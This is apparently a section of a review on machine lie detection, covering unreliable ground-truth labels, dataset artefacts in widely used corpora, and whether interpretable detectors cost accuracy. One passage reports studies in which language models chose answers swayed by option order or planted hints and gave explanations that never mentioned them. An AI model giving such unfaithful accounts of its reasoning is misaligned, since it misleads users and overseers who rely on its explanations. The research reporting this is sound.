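Only about one report in eight used labels that anyone could check. The predicted accuracies average over the review's mix of datasets, including those with unequal numbers of lies and truths, so they can be compared with each other but not with the pooled 74.4%.

The 12.8% can't be taken at face value. With only two possible verdicts, reversing the answers of a classifier that is wrong 87% of the time would make it right 87% of the time. Loconte and colleagues warn that nearly all the indirectly inferred labels belong to material found online, so their model can't fully separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the source.

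The other differences are more believable. Compared with verifiable labels, directly inferred ones lower the predicted accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. That is what errors scattered at random would do. If a classifier is right about a share *a* of the statements, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong, then:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

A classifier that is right 80% of the time would score only 74% if one label in ten were wrong.

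Errors that follow a pattern are worse because they can raise a score. If the labels come from raters who distrust accounts with few details, a classifier that counts details will match their labels and score well, whether or not the writers were lying. Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2021), in *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection*, make a similar point about studies that treat a review as fake because a site such as Yelp filtered it out. A classifier trained on those labels learns to predict which reviews the filter removes, and nobody outside the company knows how well the filter finds fakes.

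Accuracy is 5.7 points higher with unverifiable labels than with verifiable ones, which is harder to explain. Loconte and colleagues suggest that telling people to lie or be truthful may separate lies from truths more cleanly. But researchers who can't check the statements don't know how clean the separation is. *When lies are mostly truthful* describes an earlier study in which people wrote about their friends, either honestly or deceptively, and then marked which parts were false. They marked about 37% of the deceptive texts as false, but also 29% of the supposedly truthful ones. If that is typical, the two labels reflect a fairly small difference in how much people lied.

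### Lies inside true stories

Most experiments on lying treat a statement as completely true or completely false. According to *Cues to deception*, a study of Italian speakers, people outside the laboratory more often change part of a true story. Most of the words in such a statement are true, but it is still labeled a lie.

Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) collected 2,088 statements for *Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis*, the published version of *When lies are mostly truthful*. More than 1,000 people each wrote about something that had happened to them in the past two years, such as a job interview, a car accident or a speeding fine. Each person wrote one truthful account and one that included lies for a purpose, such as getting more compensation or avoiding the fine, and then copied out the parts that were lies.

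One participant truthfully described how an old man drove past a stop sign and hit the participant's car. The false version, meant to increase the payout, kept much of the story but said that the crash also injured the participant's mother and that the old man refused to admit fault.

Lies made up 32% of the words in the average deceptive account, so about two thirds of it was true. Participants said that 36% of the lies came from experiences they had been directly involved in, and 34% from imagination. This is a problem for Reality Monitoring, because a liar who borrows a detail from another occasion is remembering it rather than imagining it.

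The fine-tuned language model with the best score, 64%, did better on deceptive accounts that contained more lies. Lies made up 34% of the words in the deceptive accounts it classified correctly and 29% in those it got wrong. Another language model had scored 79% on the three deception datasets used to train it, but scored 56% on these accounts.

The small amount of lying may not be the only reason for the low scores. Each person wrote about the same event twice, so a classifier couldn't gain much from differences between writers or topics, as it can in many other datasets. But the deceptive account had to persuade an insurer, an employer or a ticket inspector, while the truthful one only had to be accurate. The deceptive accounts were also longer, at 145 words on average compared with 132, which is the opposite of what the mental effort theory predicts. Loconte and Kleinberg suspect this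 is because the instructions led people to add details. Some of the 64% may therefore reflect how people write when they want something, which would also apply to honest claimants.

### Real reviews from one place, fake ones from another

The hotel reviews mentioned earlier, the most widely used dataset in the field, have a much larger problem of this kind. Myle Ott and colleagues began collecting them in 2011. The genuine reviews come from the travel site TripAdvisor, while the fake ones come from people paid to do small online tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

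The labels may be mostly right, since the paid writers made up their reviews, but the two groups also differ in other ways. The TripAdvisor reviewers had presumably stayed at the hotel and chose to write about it, while the paid writers described an imaginary stay, for money, on a different website. An early classifier reached 89.8% accuracy and fine-tuned language models have since passed 92%, but classifiers could use any of these differences without detecting signs of lying.

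Soldner and colleagues used smartphone reviews to measure how much such differences matter. They recruited 1,169 people through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Phone owners reviewed the phone they had liked most and the one they had liked least. The researchers randomly assigned them to give either their real opinion or the opposite. Other participants wrote false reviews of phones from brands they had never owned. The researchers also collected Amazon reviews by verified buyers, matching them as closely as possible to the participants' reviews by phone and star rating.

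The researchers trained the same type of classifier on different pairs of groups. Its features were individual words, word pairs, parts of speech and LIWC categories. The researchers tested it with ten-fold cross-validation on equal numbers of lies and truths.

| Truths compared with lies | What differs besides lying | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' true reviews, owners' false reviews | Nothing intended | 60% | 70% |
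| Owners' true reviews, non-owners' false reviews | Owning the phone | 66% | 74% |
| Amazon reviews, owners' false reviews | Where the reviews come from | 87% | 84% |
| Amazon reviews, non-owners' false reviews | Both | 88% | 87–88% |

When truthful and deceptive reviews were meant to differ only in whether they were lies, accuracy was 10 percentage points above chance for positive reviews and 20 points above for negative ones. When the truthful reviews also came from a different website, accuracy rose to 37 and 34 points above chance. The classifier could then score higher by telling the websites apart, without being any better at detecting lies.

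Soldner and colleagues also trained the classifier to tell owners' truthful reviews from Amazon reviews, which were supposed to be honest too. It did almost exactly as well as when the participants' reviews were lies. The participants used words like "smartphone" and "camera" more often, while Amazon customers used more social words, perhaps because they also wrote about delivery and refunds. "Smartphone" therefore became one of the best signs of lying when participants' lies were compared with Amazon truths.

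Some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake even though the purchases were verified. Soldner and colleagues suggest that this could explain why accuracy didn't rise further when the reviews differed in honesty as well as origin. It doesn't explain how a classifier could reach about 85% accuracy when none of the reviews were intended as lies.

Even the 60% to 70% may overstate how well lies are detected. True positive reviews were about phones the writers liked, while false ones were about phones they disliked. If people like some brands more than others, the brand partly reveals whether a positive review is true. "iPhone" was one of the words that best distinguished true positive reviews from false ones.

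The exact loss for the hotel reviews is unknown, because the phone reviews covered a different subject and were tested with different classifiers. If the difference in origin and experience raised the hotel score by as much as it did for phones, about 18 to 28 points, a score of 92% would fall to between 64% and 74% without it. The loss could be larger. Soldner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people wrote one true and one false review of a hotel or product they knew, and a classifier could not tell the true reviews from the false ones.

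They also describe a collection of Amazon book reviews in which the fakes came from investigative journalism. For the genuine reviews, its makers chose books by famous authors such as Arthur Conan Doyle and Stephen King, assuming nobody would bother to fake reviews of those. A classifier can do well on such a collection by recognizing which book a review discusses, which probably explains the perfect score on book reviews mentioned earlier.

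### Women and men in the courtroom videos

*Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015) introduced the second most reused dataset, 121 video clips from public trials. The dataset is popular because the speakers had a lot at stake, unlike students in a laboratory. Its labels depend on the evidence and the verdict, so their grade is "directly inferred".

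The dataset also has a bias that has nothing to do with the courts' accuracy. Mambreyan counted the clips by the speaker's sex:

| Speaker | Clips | Labelled as lies |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 76 | 64.5% |
| Men | 45 | 26.7% |

These percentages mean that 49 of the women's clips and 12 of the men's are labeled "lie". A program that labeled every woman's clip a lie and every man's clip truthful would be right about those 49 clips and the men's other 33. That is 82 of the 121 clips, or 68%, without using anything the speakers said. Several serious classifiers score about the same on these clips. The best of the six fine-tuned models mentioned earlier scored 62.9%, though on a slightly different measure.

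Mambreyan and Punskaya tested this in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*. They trained a classifier to recognize a speaker's sex from the video and used its answer as the verdict, "lie" for women and "truth" for men. They were responding to widely publicized reports of up to 99% accuracy on this dataset. Those systems used video, where the speaker's sex is usually obvious. It is less obvious in a transcript, but a witness can still reveal it by mentioning a husband or a pregnancy.

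The sex rule can't explain a score of 99%, but it shows that a useless rule can look like a moderately good lie detector on these clips. If a court or police force used a system that had learned this rule, the system would mainly harm truthful women.

### Labels that depend on belief

Velutharambath and colleagues tried to remove such differences and see what was left. They built DeFaBel, three collections of arguments labeled only by whether the writer believed the claim. The claims were about common misconceptions, such as that camels store water in their humps (they store fat) or that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion.

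For the first collection, German speakers received a claim and had to write a convincing argument for it. The researchers asked them whether they believed the claim only after they had written the argument. This produced 1,031 arguments, 643 of them deceptive. The order was a weakness, because people who have just defended a claim may come to believe it. They would then report a belief they hadn't held while writing, and their deceptive argument would be labelled truthful.

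The researchers changed the procedure for the second German collection (968 arguments) and an English one (804 arguments). Participants saw five pairs of opposing claims and picked the one claim they believed most strongly. They confirmed their choice and gave their reasons. Then they wrote two arguments, one for the claim and one for its opposite, in random order. To motivate them, the researchers offered a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum.

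This design strongly supports the second premise because each participant wrote one lie and one truth about the same topic, on the same website and with the same goal of persuading someone. The labels still depend on what participants said they believed, but participants had committed to those stated beliefs before writing.

Velutharambath and colleagues found that the usual cues to lying almost disappeared. They measured more than 50 cues, including length, pronouns, emotional words and details of time and place. No correlation with lying was larger than 0.09 in any of the three collections, and none was statistically significant after correcting for the number of cues tested. A correlation of 0.09 corresponds to about 54% accuracy for one cue used alone. With this many cues and only 800 to 1,000 texts, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of about that size.

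The correction is strict, so the study could have missed some weak cues. In the English collection, a correlation had to reach about 0.12 to count as significant. A cue of typical strength in earlier research (g = 0.26) has a correlation of about 0.13, so it would have reached significance slightly more than half the time. If many cues of that strength had been present in the three collections, the study would probably have detected at least one, but it could have missed weaker ones.

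Classifiers can combine weak cues, so the researchers also trained several kinds of classifier on these collections and on four older English ones. The table shows accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation for the best cue-based classifier and for a fine-tuned language model.

| Statements | Number | Always giving the common answer | Best classifier using cues | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
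| DeFaBel, first German collection | 1,031 | 64% | 63% | 64% |
| DeFaBel, second German collection | 968 | 50% | 54% | 46% |
| DeFaBel, English | 804 | 50% | 52% | 48% |
| Opinions on moral issues and friends | 1,200 | 50% | 66% | 70% |
| Opinions on moral issues | 2,500 | 50% | 74% | 83% |
| Plans for the coming week | 1,640 | 54% | 64% | 70% |
| Single sentences on any subject | 7,168 | 50% | 58% | 67% |

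On DeFaBel, the classifiers did about as well as guessing. A shortage of training examples isn't a good explanation, because the collection of 1,200 opinions is only slightly larger and the same methods reached 66% to 70% accuracy on it. On English arguments about claims absent from the training data, the trained classifiers again did about as well as guessing, with 47% to 53% accuracy.

General language models didn't do better either. Four of them, prompted for a verdict without training on the task, were 50% to 54% accurate on the two balanced collections and classified most of the arguments as truthful. One, Mistral, often gave factual accuracy as its reason, although its prompt stated that the writer's intention mattered more. For example, one participant believed that camels store water but argued, dishonestly, that they store fat, and Mistral classified the argument as truthful because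 the information was correct.

### Whether arguments are a special case

Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier successes were probably due more to dataset artefacts than to general signs of lying. Their results fit this explanation, but directly show only that these methods can't detect lies in arguments of this kind. The other datasets could contain real signs of lying that arguments lack.

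The paper itself gives a reason to think so. Defending a position takes persuasive skills, which work in much the same way whether or not the writer believes the position. The writer can plan the text, choose good examples and sound confident. A debater who is assigned the unpopular side isn't necessarily under more strain than the opponent.

The cue theories also give little reason to expect a difference here. Reality Monitoring doesn't apply, because an argument about camels doesn't describe a remembered event, whether or not the writer believes it. The verifiability approach doesn't apply either, because the writer is hiding only a belief, which nobody can check by looking up a name or a date. Few people have strong feelings about camels, so there is also little guilt or hidden emotion to detect. People tend to have stronger feelings about abortion or a friend, and a classifier may succeed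 on those topics by picking up how the writer really feels, as the experiment with a small model's activations suggested.

So the DeFaBel result may not apply to someone who invents an alibi or a holiday. The 70% accuracy on plans for the coming week suggests this, and the fine-tuned model reached 70% again on plans that weren't in its training data. But different people wrote the true and false plans, and the comparison doesn't rule out artefacts. The embedded lies are better evidence because the same people wrote about the same events and accuracy was still 64%, although the two accounts differed in purpose.

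The artefact explanation is therefore well supported for the hotel reviews and the courtroom videos, but unproven for accounts of personal experience. In the two experiments on personal experience that removed the most obvious differences, accuracy was between 60% and 70%. That range is a more reasonable estimate than 85% or 90% of the accuracy these systems achieve by detecting lies, though it may still be too high.

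### An experiment that would decide

Velutharambath and colleagues propose comparing arguments with more spontaneous kinds of communication. To settle the question, the comparison would have to use the same people for both and control both kinds of lie equally well.

Suppose each participant spends an hour on a random half of a list of small tasks, such as repairing a lamp or buying something from a particular shop, while a camera records them. Participants then describe one task they did and falsely claim to have done another. They also write one argument they believe and one they don't, as in DeFaBel. The instructions, the audience and the reward for being believed are the same for truths and lies.

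The researchers could check the labels on the accounts against the video. Because the tasks are assigned at random, repairing the lamp would come up about equally often in true and false accounts, so a classifier couldn't use the topic to identify the lies. The researchers would train the same kinds of classifier separately on accounts and arguments, using equal numbers of each, and test them on people and topics not in the training data. With 2,000 test statements of each type, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

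If accuracy fell to about 50% for both accounts of personal experience and arguments, that would be strong evidence that artefacts produced the higher scores on earlier accounts. If it stayed at 60% or more for accounts but not for arguments, the classifiers would be detecting something about lying, and DeFaBel would be a special case. If they could also detect the dishonest arguments, the most likely explanation for the DeFaBel result would be that dataset's trivial claims and low stakes.

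## Whether making a detector understandable lowers its accuracy

In the experiment with phone reviews, the researchers discovered that "smartphone" was a false sign of lying because they could see which words their classifier relied on. Nobody can do this directly with a fine-tuned language model, because its output depends on millions of numbers that have no plain meaning. Many people in machine learning accept this because they expect that a detector simple enough to understand would make more mistakes.

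### Disclosure, interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

People use the word "transparent" for three different things, and only one of them could make a detector less accurate.

Transparency in the strict sense means that the developer publishes how the system works, what data it learned from and how often it is wrong, preferably with separate figures for lies and truths. Loconte and colleagues recommend model cards, which are standard summaries of a model's data, training, testing and intended uses. Publishing a model card doesn't change the system's verdicts, so it can't lower accuracy.

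An interpretable model is one whose rule or weights show people how it reaches a verdict. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's verdict that a second method produces afterwards. The explanation may be wrong, but it doesn't change the verdict, so it doesn't lower accuracy. A trade-off between transparency and accuracy can therefore arise only when an interpretable model replaces an opaque one.

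Even a simple model can be opaque if its owner keeps it secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a program used in the US justice system to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Its owner keeps the formula secret, but the documentation suggests that people could understand it if it were published. Conversely, a company could publish thorough error rates for a neural network whose workings nobody can understand.

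The simplest interpretable model is a cutoff on one cue. Suppose a program calls a statement truthful if it contains at least three names, dates or times. An innocent suspect gives this account of the night of a burglary:

"I stayed in on Saturday. I was tired, so I watched a film and went to bed early. Nobody called."

The program counts only one detail, "Saturday", so it classifies the statement as a lie. The suspect can see exactly why, and can object that there is little to report about a quiet evening.

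A small weighted sum is nearly as easy to follow. The weights here are invented, and a positive total means "lie".

| Feature | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | 1.0 |
| Names, dates and times ("Saturday") | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Exclusive words (such as "but") | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Motion verbs ("went") | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 0.7 |

Logistic regression converts the total of 0.7 into a deception score of 0.67, so this model also classifies the statement as a lie. If the suspect had named the film and the time it started, the total would have fallen to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, and the model would have classified the statement as truthful. The suspect, a lawyer or a judge can do this arithmetic and decide whether the name of a film should matter so much.

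A weighted sum is harder to understand when it has many terms. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. If a logistic regression has a weight for each of several thousand words, a person can read any one of the weights but can't take in the whole model.

### How LIME explains a verdict

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a widely used way of explaining opaque classifiers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's answers. For a text, it works like this:

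1. Make many altered copies of the statement, each with some words deleted at random.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record its scores.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. Fit a small weighted sum that predicts the scores from which words are present, using only a limited number of words.

The weights in this small model are the explanation. Suppose an opaque detector gives these scores to the suspect's statement and four of the altered copies:

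| Version | Deception score |
|---|---|
| Full statement | 0.70 |
| Without "Saturday" | 0.80 |
| Without "went" | 0.62 |
| Without "film" | 0.70 |
| Without "Saturday" and "went" | 0.72 |

Deleting "Saturday" raises the score by 0.10, deleting "went" lowers it by 0.08, and deleting "film" makes no difference. LIME would therefore show that "went" counted toward a lie and "Saturday" toward the truth. This describes only how the detector responds to small changes in one statement, and "went" could count toward the truth in another.

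Ilias, Soldner and Kleinberg (2022), in *Explainable Verbal Deception Detection using Transformers*, used LIME to estimate which words influenced a detector built from the language model BERT. The statements described people's plans for the coming week. In a truthful statement that the detector judged correctly, words such as "swimming" counted toward the truth and personal pronouns toward a lie. In a truthful statement that it got wrong, the words that counted toward a lie included "congratulate", "accomplishment" and "graduated", which would give an honest person good reason to object to the judgment.

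### Why the stated reasons may not be the real ones

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and an accused person can't tell whether their case is in that 10%.

Even an explanation that always predicts the verdict correctly can give the wrong reason for it. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores in which race mattered, and concluded that COMPAS was biased by race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Similarly, suppose a detector used the video in the courtroom clips to tell women from men, and researchers fitted a second model to its verdicts using only the transcripts. In the second model, the word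 "husband" might appear to be the reason for the verdicts.

LIME assumes that the effects of words add up, at least for texts close to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if the classifier responds to words in more complicated combinations. They suggest measuring how well LIME's small model fits the classifier's scores and showing users the result. Many of the altered copies LIME uses are also broken sentences, and the classifier may respond to those differently than to normal ones.

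A user can ask a prompted language model to explain its verdict, but the explanation is more generated text, not a record of how the model reached that verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes several experiments that show the difference. In one, researchers reordered the options in multiple-choice questions to favor a certain answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that answer, but their explanations never mentioned the order. In another, the question included a hint such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose C and gave reasons for it. They almost never said that the hint had influenced them, though they would often have answered differently without it.

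The problem also occurs without the misleading cue planted in those experiments. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research finding that more advanced models can answer "Yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, concludes that the reasoning these models write out is often a justification made up afterwards.

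None of these experiments was about lie detection, but prompted lie detectors can also be influenced by factors that their explanations may omit. In the 2026 experiment by Markowitz and Levine, the verdicts depended heavily on which theory was in the instructions. An explanation of one of those verdicts might cite a lack of detail, even though different instructions would have reversed the verdict.

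A model's stated reason can also be a poor one even if the model actually used it. In the study by Miah and colleagues, a language model classified 19 statements as truthful and cited their specific detail as the reason, but 7 of them were lies.

### The case for opaque detectors

The argument that an opaque detector is worth having despite these problems has four premises:

1. Opaque models are more accurate than interpretable ones.
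2. The extra accuracy comes from detecting lies, not from dataset artefacts.
3. Interpretable models can't catch up.
4. The extra accuracy is worth more than reasons that an accused person could contest.

### How much more accurate opaque models are

In their meta-analysis, Loconte and colleagues found only small differences between simple and complex methods. The table shows the accuracy their statistical model predicts for each. Like the predictions for ground truth, these can be compared with each other but not with the pooled 74.4%.

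| | Method | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| How the text becomes numbers | Linguistic features, such as LIWC categories | 78.0% |
| | Counts of individual words and phrases | 81.1% |
| | Embeddings | 79.5% |
| | Combinations of these | 81.9% |
| Type of classifier | Older statistical methods, such as logistic regression | 79.9% |
| | Transformer models, such as BERT | 83.4% |
| | Large language models | 78.7% |

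Counting individual words adds 3.1 percentage points of accuracy over linguistic features, while embeddings, which are harder to read, add only 1.5. The gains therefore don't come from making the features harder to read. Transformer models have the largest advantage of any classifier type, at 3.5 points over the older statistical methods. Large language models, which researchers mostly used by prompting, are 1.2 points less accurate than the older methods.

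The 3.5 points are an inexact measure of how much accuracy a detector loses by being interpretable. Transformer models almost always use embeddings, so Loconte and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of the classifier from that of the features. Some of the older methods are also hard to interpret.

Ilias and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using 1,640 statements about plans. The best of their six BERT models was right 70.6% of the time. In an earlier study of the same statements, a random forest (a classifier in which many decision trees vote) scored 68.5% using the 93 LIWC categories. Human judges scored 50.2%.

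BERT's 2.1-point lead is smaller than the standard deviation of its accuracy across repeated tests, which was 2.6 points. The best model also read two answers from each participant, a description of their plan and then information meant to show that they were telling the truth. The three BERT models that read only the first answer scored between 66.4% and 69.3%.

For a second collection, 512 people each wrote seven truths and seven lies. BERT's best score on it was 68.4%, slightly below the 69.5% of a simpler classifier that only counted parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs.

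The random forest isn't interpretable either. Its 93 features have plain meanings, but nobody can easily follow how its many trees vote on them. So even the 2.1 points don't measure how much accuracy is lost by making a detector interpretable.

The clearest evidence for the first premise comes from Velutharambath and colleagues. On the four older collections they tested, the fine-tuned language model was between four and nine points more accurate than the best classifier using cues. On one of these, the same collection of plans, the language model scored 70%. The random forest reached 68.5% on those plans, so a better classifier using readable features might close most of the gap there.

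The holiday interviews also show a gap, with 69.4% for features based on theory and 77.3% for features chosen from the data. Both classifiers used features that people can understand, such as word counts, so this isn't a comparison between interpretable and opaque models. *Opportunities and Challenges of Automated Verbal Deception Detection* (Loconte, 2026) reports that the difference isn't statistically significant (p = .369 after adjustment for multiple comparisons), although a study with only 62 transcripts could easily miss a real difference.

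Loconte's detailed results allow a fairer comparison. Logistic regression, whose weights people can read, scored up to 68.3% with the theory-based features and 73.3% with the others. The best classifier of any kind scored only one point higher with the theory-based features and four points higher with the others.

Opaque models without training for the task have no such advantage. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) tested four prompted language models on the 1,600 hotel reviews and found them between 55% and 67% accurate. The best of the four had an F1 score of 0.59, compared with 0.88 for a logistic regression trained on the words of the same reviews.

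Fine-tuned models are probably a few points more accurate than the best interpretable ones, though the gap ranges from zero to about nine points depending on the statements and methods compared.

### Whether the extra accuracy comes from detecting lies

A more flexible model is better at finding any difference between lies and truths, including differences caused by how researchers collected the statements. On the hotel reviews, fine-tuned models reach about 92% accuracy, slightly better than the logistic regression by Qu and colleagues. But people can see which words the logistic regression used as signs of a genuine review, such as "location", "bathroom" and "small", and which it used as signs of a fake, such as "luxury", "husband" and "Chicago".

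The name "Chicago" was a sign that a review was fake, even though all the hotels were in Chicago. Qu and colleagues think that writers of fake reviews tend to repeat the hotel's full name, including the city. The classifier was 74% accurate when they tested it on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. The names of those cities were also among the strongest signs of a fake review in that set.

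That supports their explanation, but it doesn't show that repeating the name is a sign of lying in general. Paid writers also produced the fake reviews in the new cities, and they may have repeated the hotel's name because of the assignment. Because the weights are visible, anyone can raise this doubt and test it. A fine-tuned model may rely on the same repetition without anyone noticing.

Qu and colleagues also tried features that describe broader writing habits, such as how much a review mentions hotels and cities by name. Adding these to the word counts raised accuracy in the new cities from 74% to 78%, so features that made more sense to people also improved the classifier. However, the researchers needed an opaque language model to calculate them.

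Post-hoc explanations can also expose false cues. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages came from a discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. An approximate explanation can reveal a mistake this large, but a person contesting an accusation needs a more precise one, because a small error in the explanation could hide the real reason for the verdict.

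People can't always tell whether a cue is spurious just by seeing it. In the plans that Ilias and colleagues analyzed, the LIWC category most strongly associated with lying was apostrophes, and the one most associated with telling the truth was words about eating. None of the usual theories of lying predicts either result. Liars may have written less formally, or the results may be peculiar to this collection.

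Removing a false cue can also make a good detector look worse. In the phone reviews, accuracy was much lower when the classifier couldn't use the difference between websites. An interpretable model whose developers have found and removed such cues may therefore score lower than an opaque model that nobody has checked, but do better on statements from other sources.

Still, some of the opaque models' advantage may come from detecting lies rather than artefacts. A fine-tuned language model did best on the embedded-lies collection, one of the better-controlled ones. Fine-tuning gave no advantage on the DeFaBel arguments, but no other method worked there either. Nobody has yet measured how much of the advantage remains once the artefacts are removed.

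### Whether interpretable models can catch up

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule. When the features have natural meanings, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. On one set of data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was no more accurate than a model with three rules, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. The three-rule model predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

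- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses.
- The person has more than three prior offenses.

Rudin also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy, because people who understand a model can find and correct mistakes in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

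Rudin gives a reason why good interpretable models should exist. When data are limited, many different models usually fit them almost equally well. Rudin calls this group of models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one model that people can understand. In lie detection, very different methods often score within a few points of each other, as we would expect if the Rashomon set were large.

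This argument doesn't show how to find the interpretable model, or that one exists for every dataset. Rudin's claim is also strongest for data whose meaning is clear, such as ages and arrest records. A statement is raw text, so someone has to decide which features of it to count. Rudin argues that interpretable models can succeed even with raw data, and gives the example of neural networks that classify a picture of a bird by comparing its parts with parts of known pictures. These networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from. The same approach may not work for lies, because researchers don't agree on which parts of a statement indicate lying.

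A further difficulty is that cues to lying are weak. If a detector needs many of them, a model short enough to understand may have to leave some out. The earlier formula for combining cues gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy this would lose. The table compares a model with seven cues, about as many as a person can keep in mind, with one that has 25. Each cue has the typical strength of g = 0.26.

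| | 7 cues | 25 cues | Cost of the shorter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues are independent | 63% | 74% | 11 points |
| Every pair of cues has a correlation of 0.1 | 61% | 64% | 3 points |

Limiting the model to seven cues would greatly reduce its accuracy if the cues were independent. But real cues overlap, and even a small overlap reduces the loss to about three points. A few stronger cues, such as the number of checkable details, would reduce it further. The third premise may therefore be true of very short models, but the loss is probably small.

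Building a good interpretable model also takes more time and expertise, and a company may earn less from a rule that anyone can copy. Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For lie detectors, even the weaker rule would mean measuring the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy instead of assuming it exists.

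### Whether a few points are worth the loss of reasons

People who would accept lower accuracy for an understandable detector are thinking mainly of courts, airports and police interviews. Loconte and colleagues write that the reasons for a decision matter as much as the decision in such settings. They consider a basis in psychological theory a significant advantage "even if at the expense of reduced accuracy". Only the models that used linguistic features could be connected to a theory, and fewer than half of those models were connected to one.

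The psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer argue in the University of Würzburg's *Warning from the Scientific Community* (2024) that people can't critically evaluate an algorithm's decision, or discuss why it was wrong, if nobody knows how the algorithm reached it. Ilias and colleagues cite ALGO-CARE, a British ethics framework for data science in policing, which gives people a right to trace how an automated decision was made.

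Reasons also help people correct a verdict with information the detector doesn't have. If an interrogator can see that a suspect's account of Saturday scored badly because it contained few specifics, they can take into account that the suspect stayed at home or was speaking a second language. Given only the score, the interrogator wouldn't know whether it already reflected those facts or how much to adjust it.

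An understandable detector also makes simple errors easier to catch. Rudin calculates that if people make mistakes in 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. A transcript of a long interview could easily contain errors too. A suspect can point out a missing name only if they know that the detector uses names.

The case for putting accuracy first starts with how poorly people detect lies. Loconte and colleagues, who also make this case, point out that critics hold algorithms to a high standard while treating human judgment as the normal alternative, despite extensive evidence that it is barely better than chance. People aren't very transparent either, since the eye contact they say they look for has little to do with their verdicts. Every mistake also harms someone, and a truthful person might prefer a detector that clears them without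 giving reasons to one that wrongly accuses them and explains why.

An understandable rule is also easier to cheat. Rudin replies that a well-designed system encourages real improvement, as when people raise their credit scores by becoming more creditworthy. That reply works poorly for lie detection, because adding invented details to a false alibi doesn't make it truer. It works better if the rule rewards details that investigators can check.

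The poor record of human judges supports using a classifier but does little to justify choosing an opaque one. In the holiday interviews, untrained people were right about 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the best logistic regression and 77% for the best classifier of any kind. Logistic regression, whose weights people can read, therefore achieved most of the improvement over human judges.

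Out of 1,000 plans like those that Ilias and colleagues studied, the best BERT model would misjudge about 294 and the random forest about 315. The BERT model would misjudge about 21 fewer people, but the 294 it did misjudge would have only a post-hoc explanation to contest. When a detector is used to accuse individual people of lying, an interpretable model is the better choice unless the opaque one is more accurate by a much larger margin than this on well-controlled statements. A website that uses a detector to choose which of its millions of reviews a person should check has less need for explanations, and even a small gain in accuracy might save it a lot of work.

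Another option, suggested by Loconte and colleagues, is to have software count meaningful cues, such as checkable details, and let a person judge whether the statement is truthful. Anyone could then check the counts against the text.

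## What happens when people decide with the machine's help

The usual answer to the fear of automated accusations is to let software present its findings while a person decides. The European AI Act requires human oversight of AI in high-stakes uses (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond AI advice*). The hope is that the program will combine many weak cues without getting tired or inconsistent, and that the person will notice things the program can't.

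Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, give an example of a clue that a person might notice but a program that counts words would miss. A traveler says they will take the London Underground from Stansted Airport. A reader who knows London would be suspicious, because the Underground doesn't run there.

### How good a reviewer has to be

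People can err by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance) or by accepting incorrect advice (over-reliance). Experiments can separate the two by having people judge each item twice. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), for example, participants judge a hotel review alone, then again after seeing a program's verdict with the influential words highlighted.

Suppose a classifier is right about 70 of 100 statements, and a reviewer reverses half of its verdicts without being able to tell which are wrong. The reviewer corrects 15 errors and creates 35 new ones, so accuracy falls to 50%. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy, the reviewer improves on it only when:

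share of wrong verdicts reversed / share of right verdicts reversed > a / (1 − a)

To improve on a classifier that is 70% accurate, a reviewer must be more than 2.3 times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one. At 87% accuracy, the ratio must exceed 6.7. This is hard for people who can barely tell lies from truths. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that combining people with AI tends to help on tasks where people are better than the AI and to hurt where the AI is better.

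### Judges who could overrule a classifier

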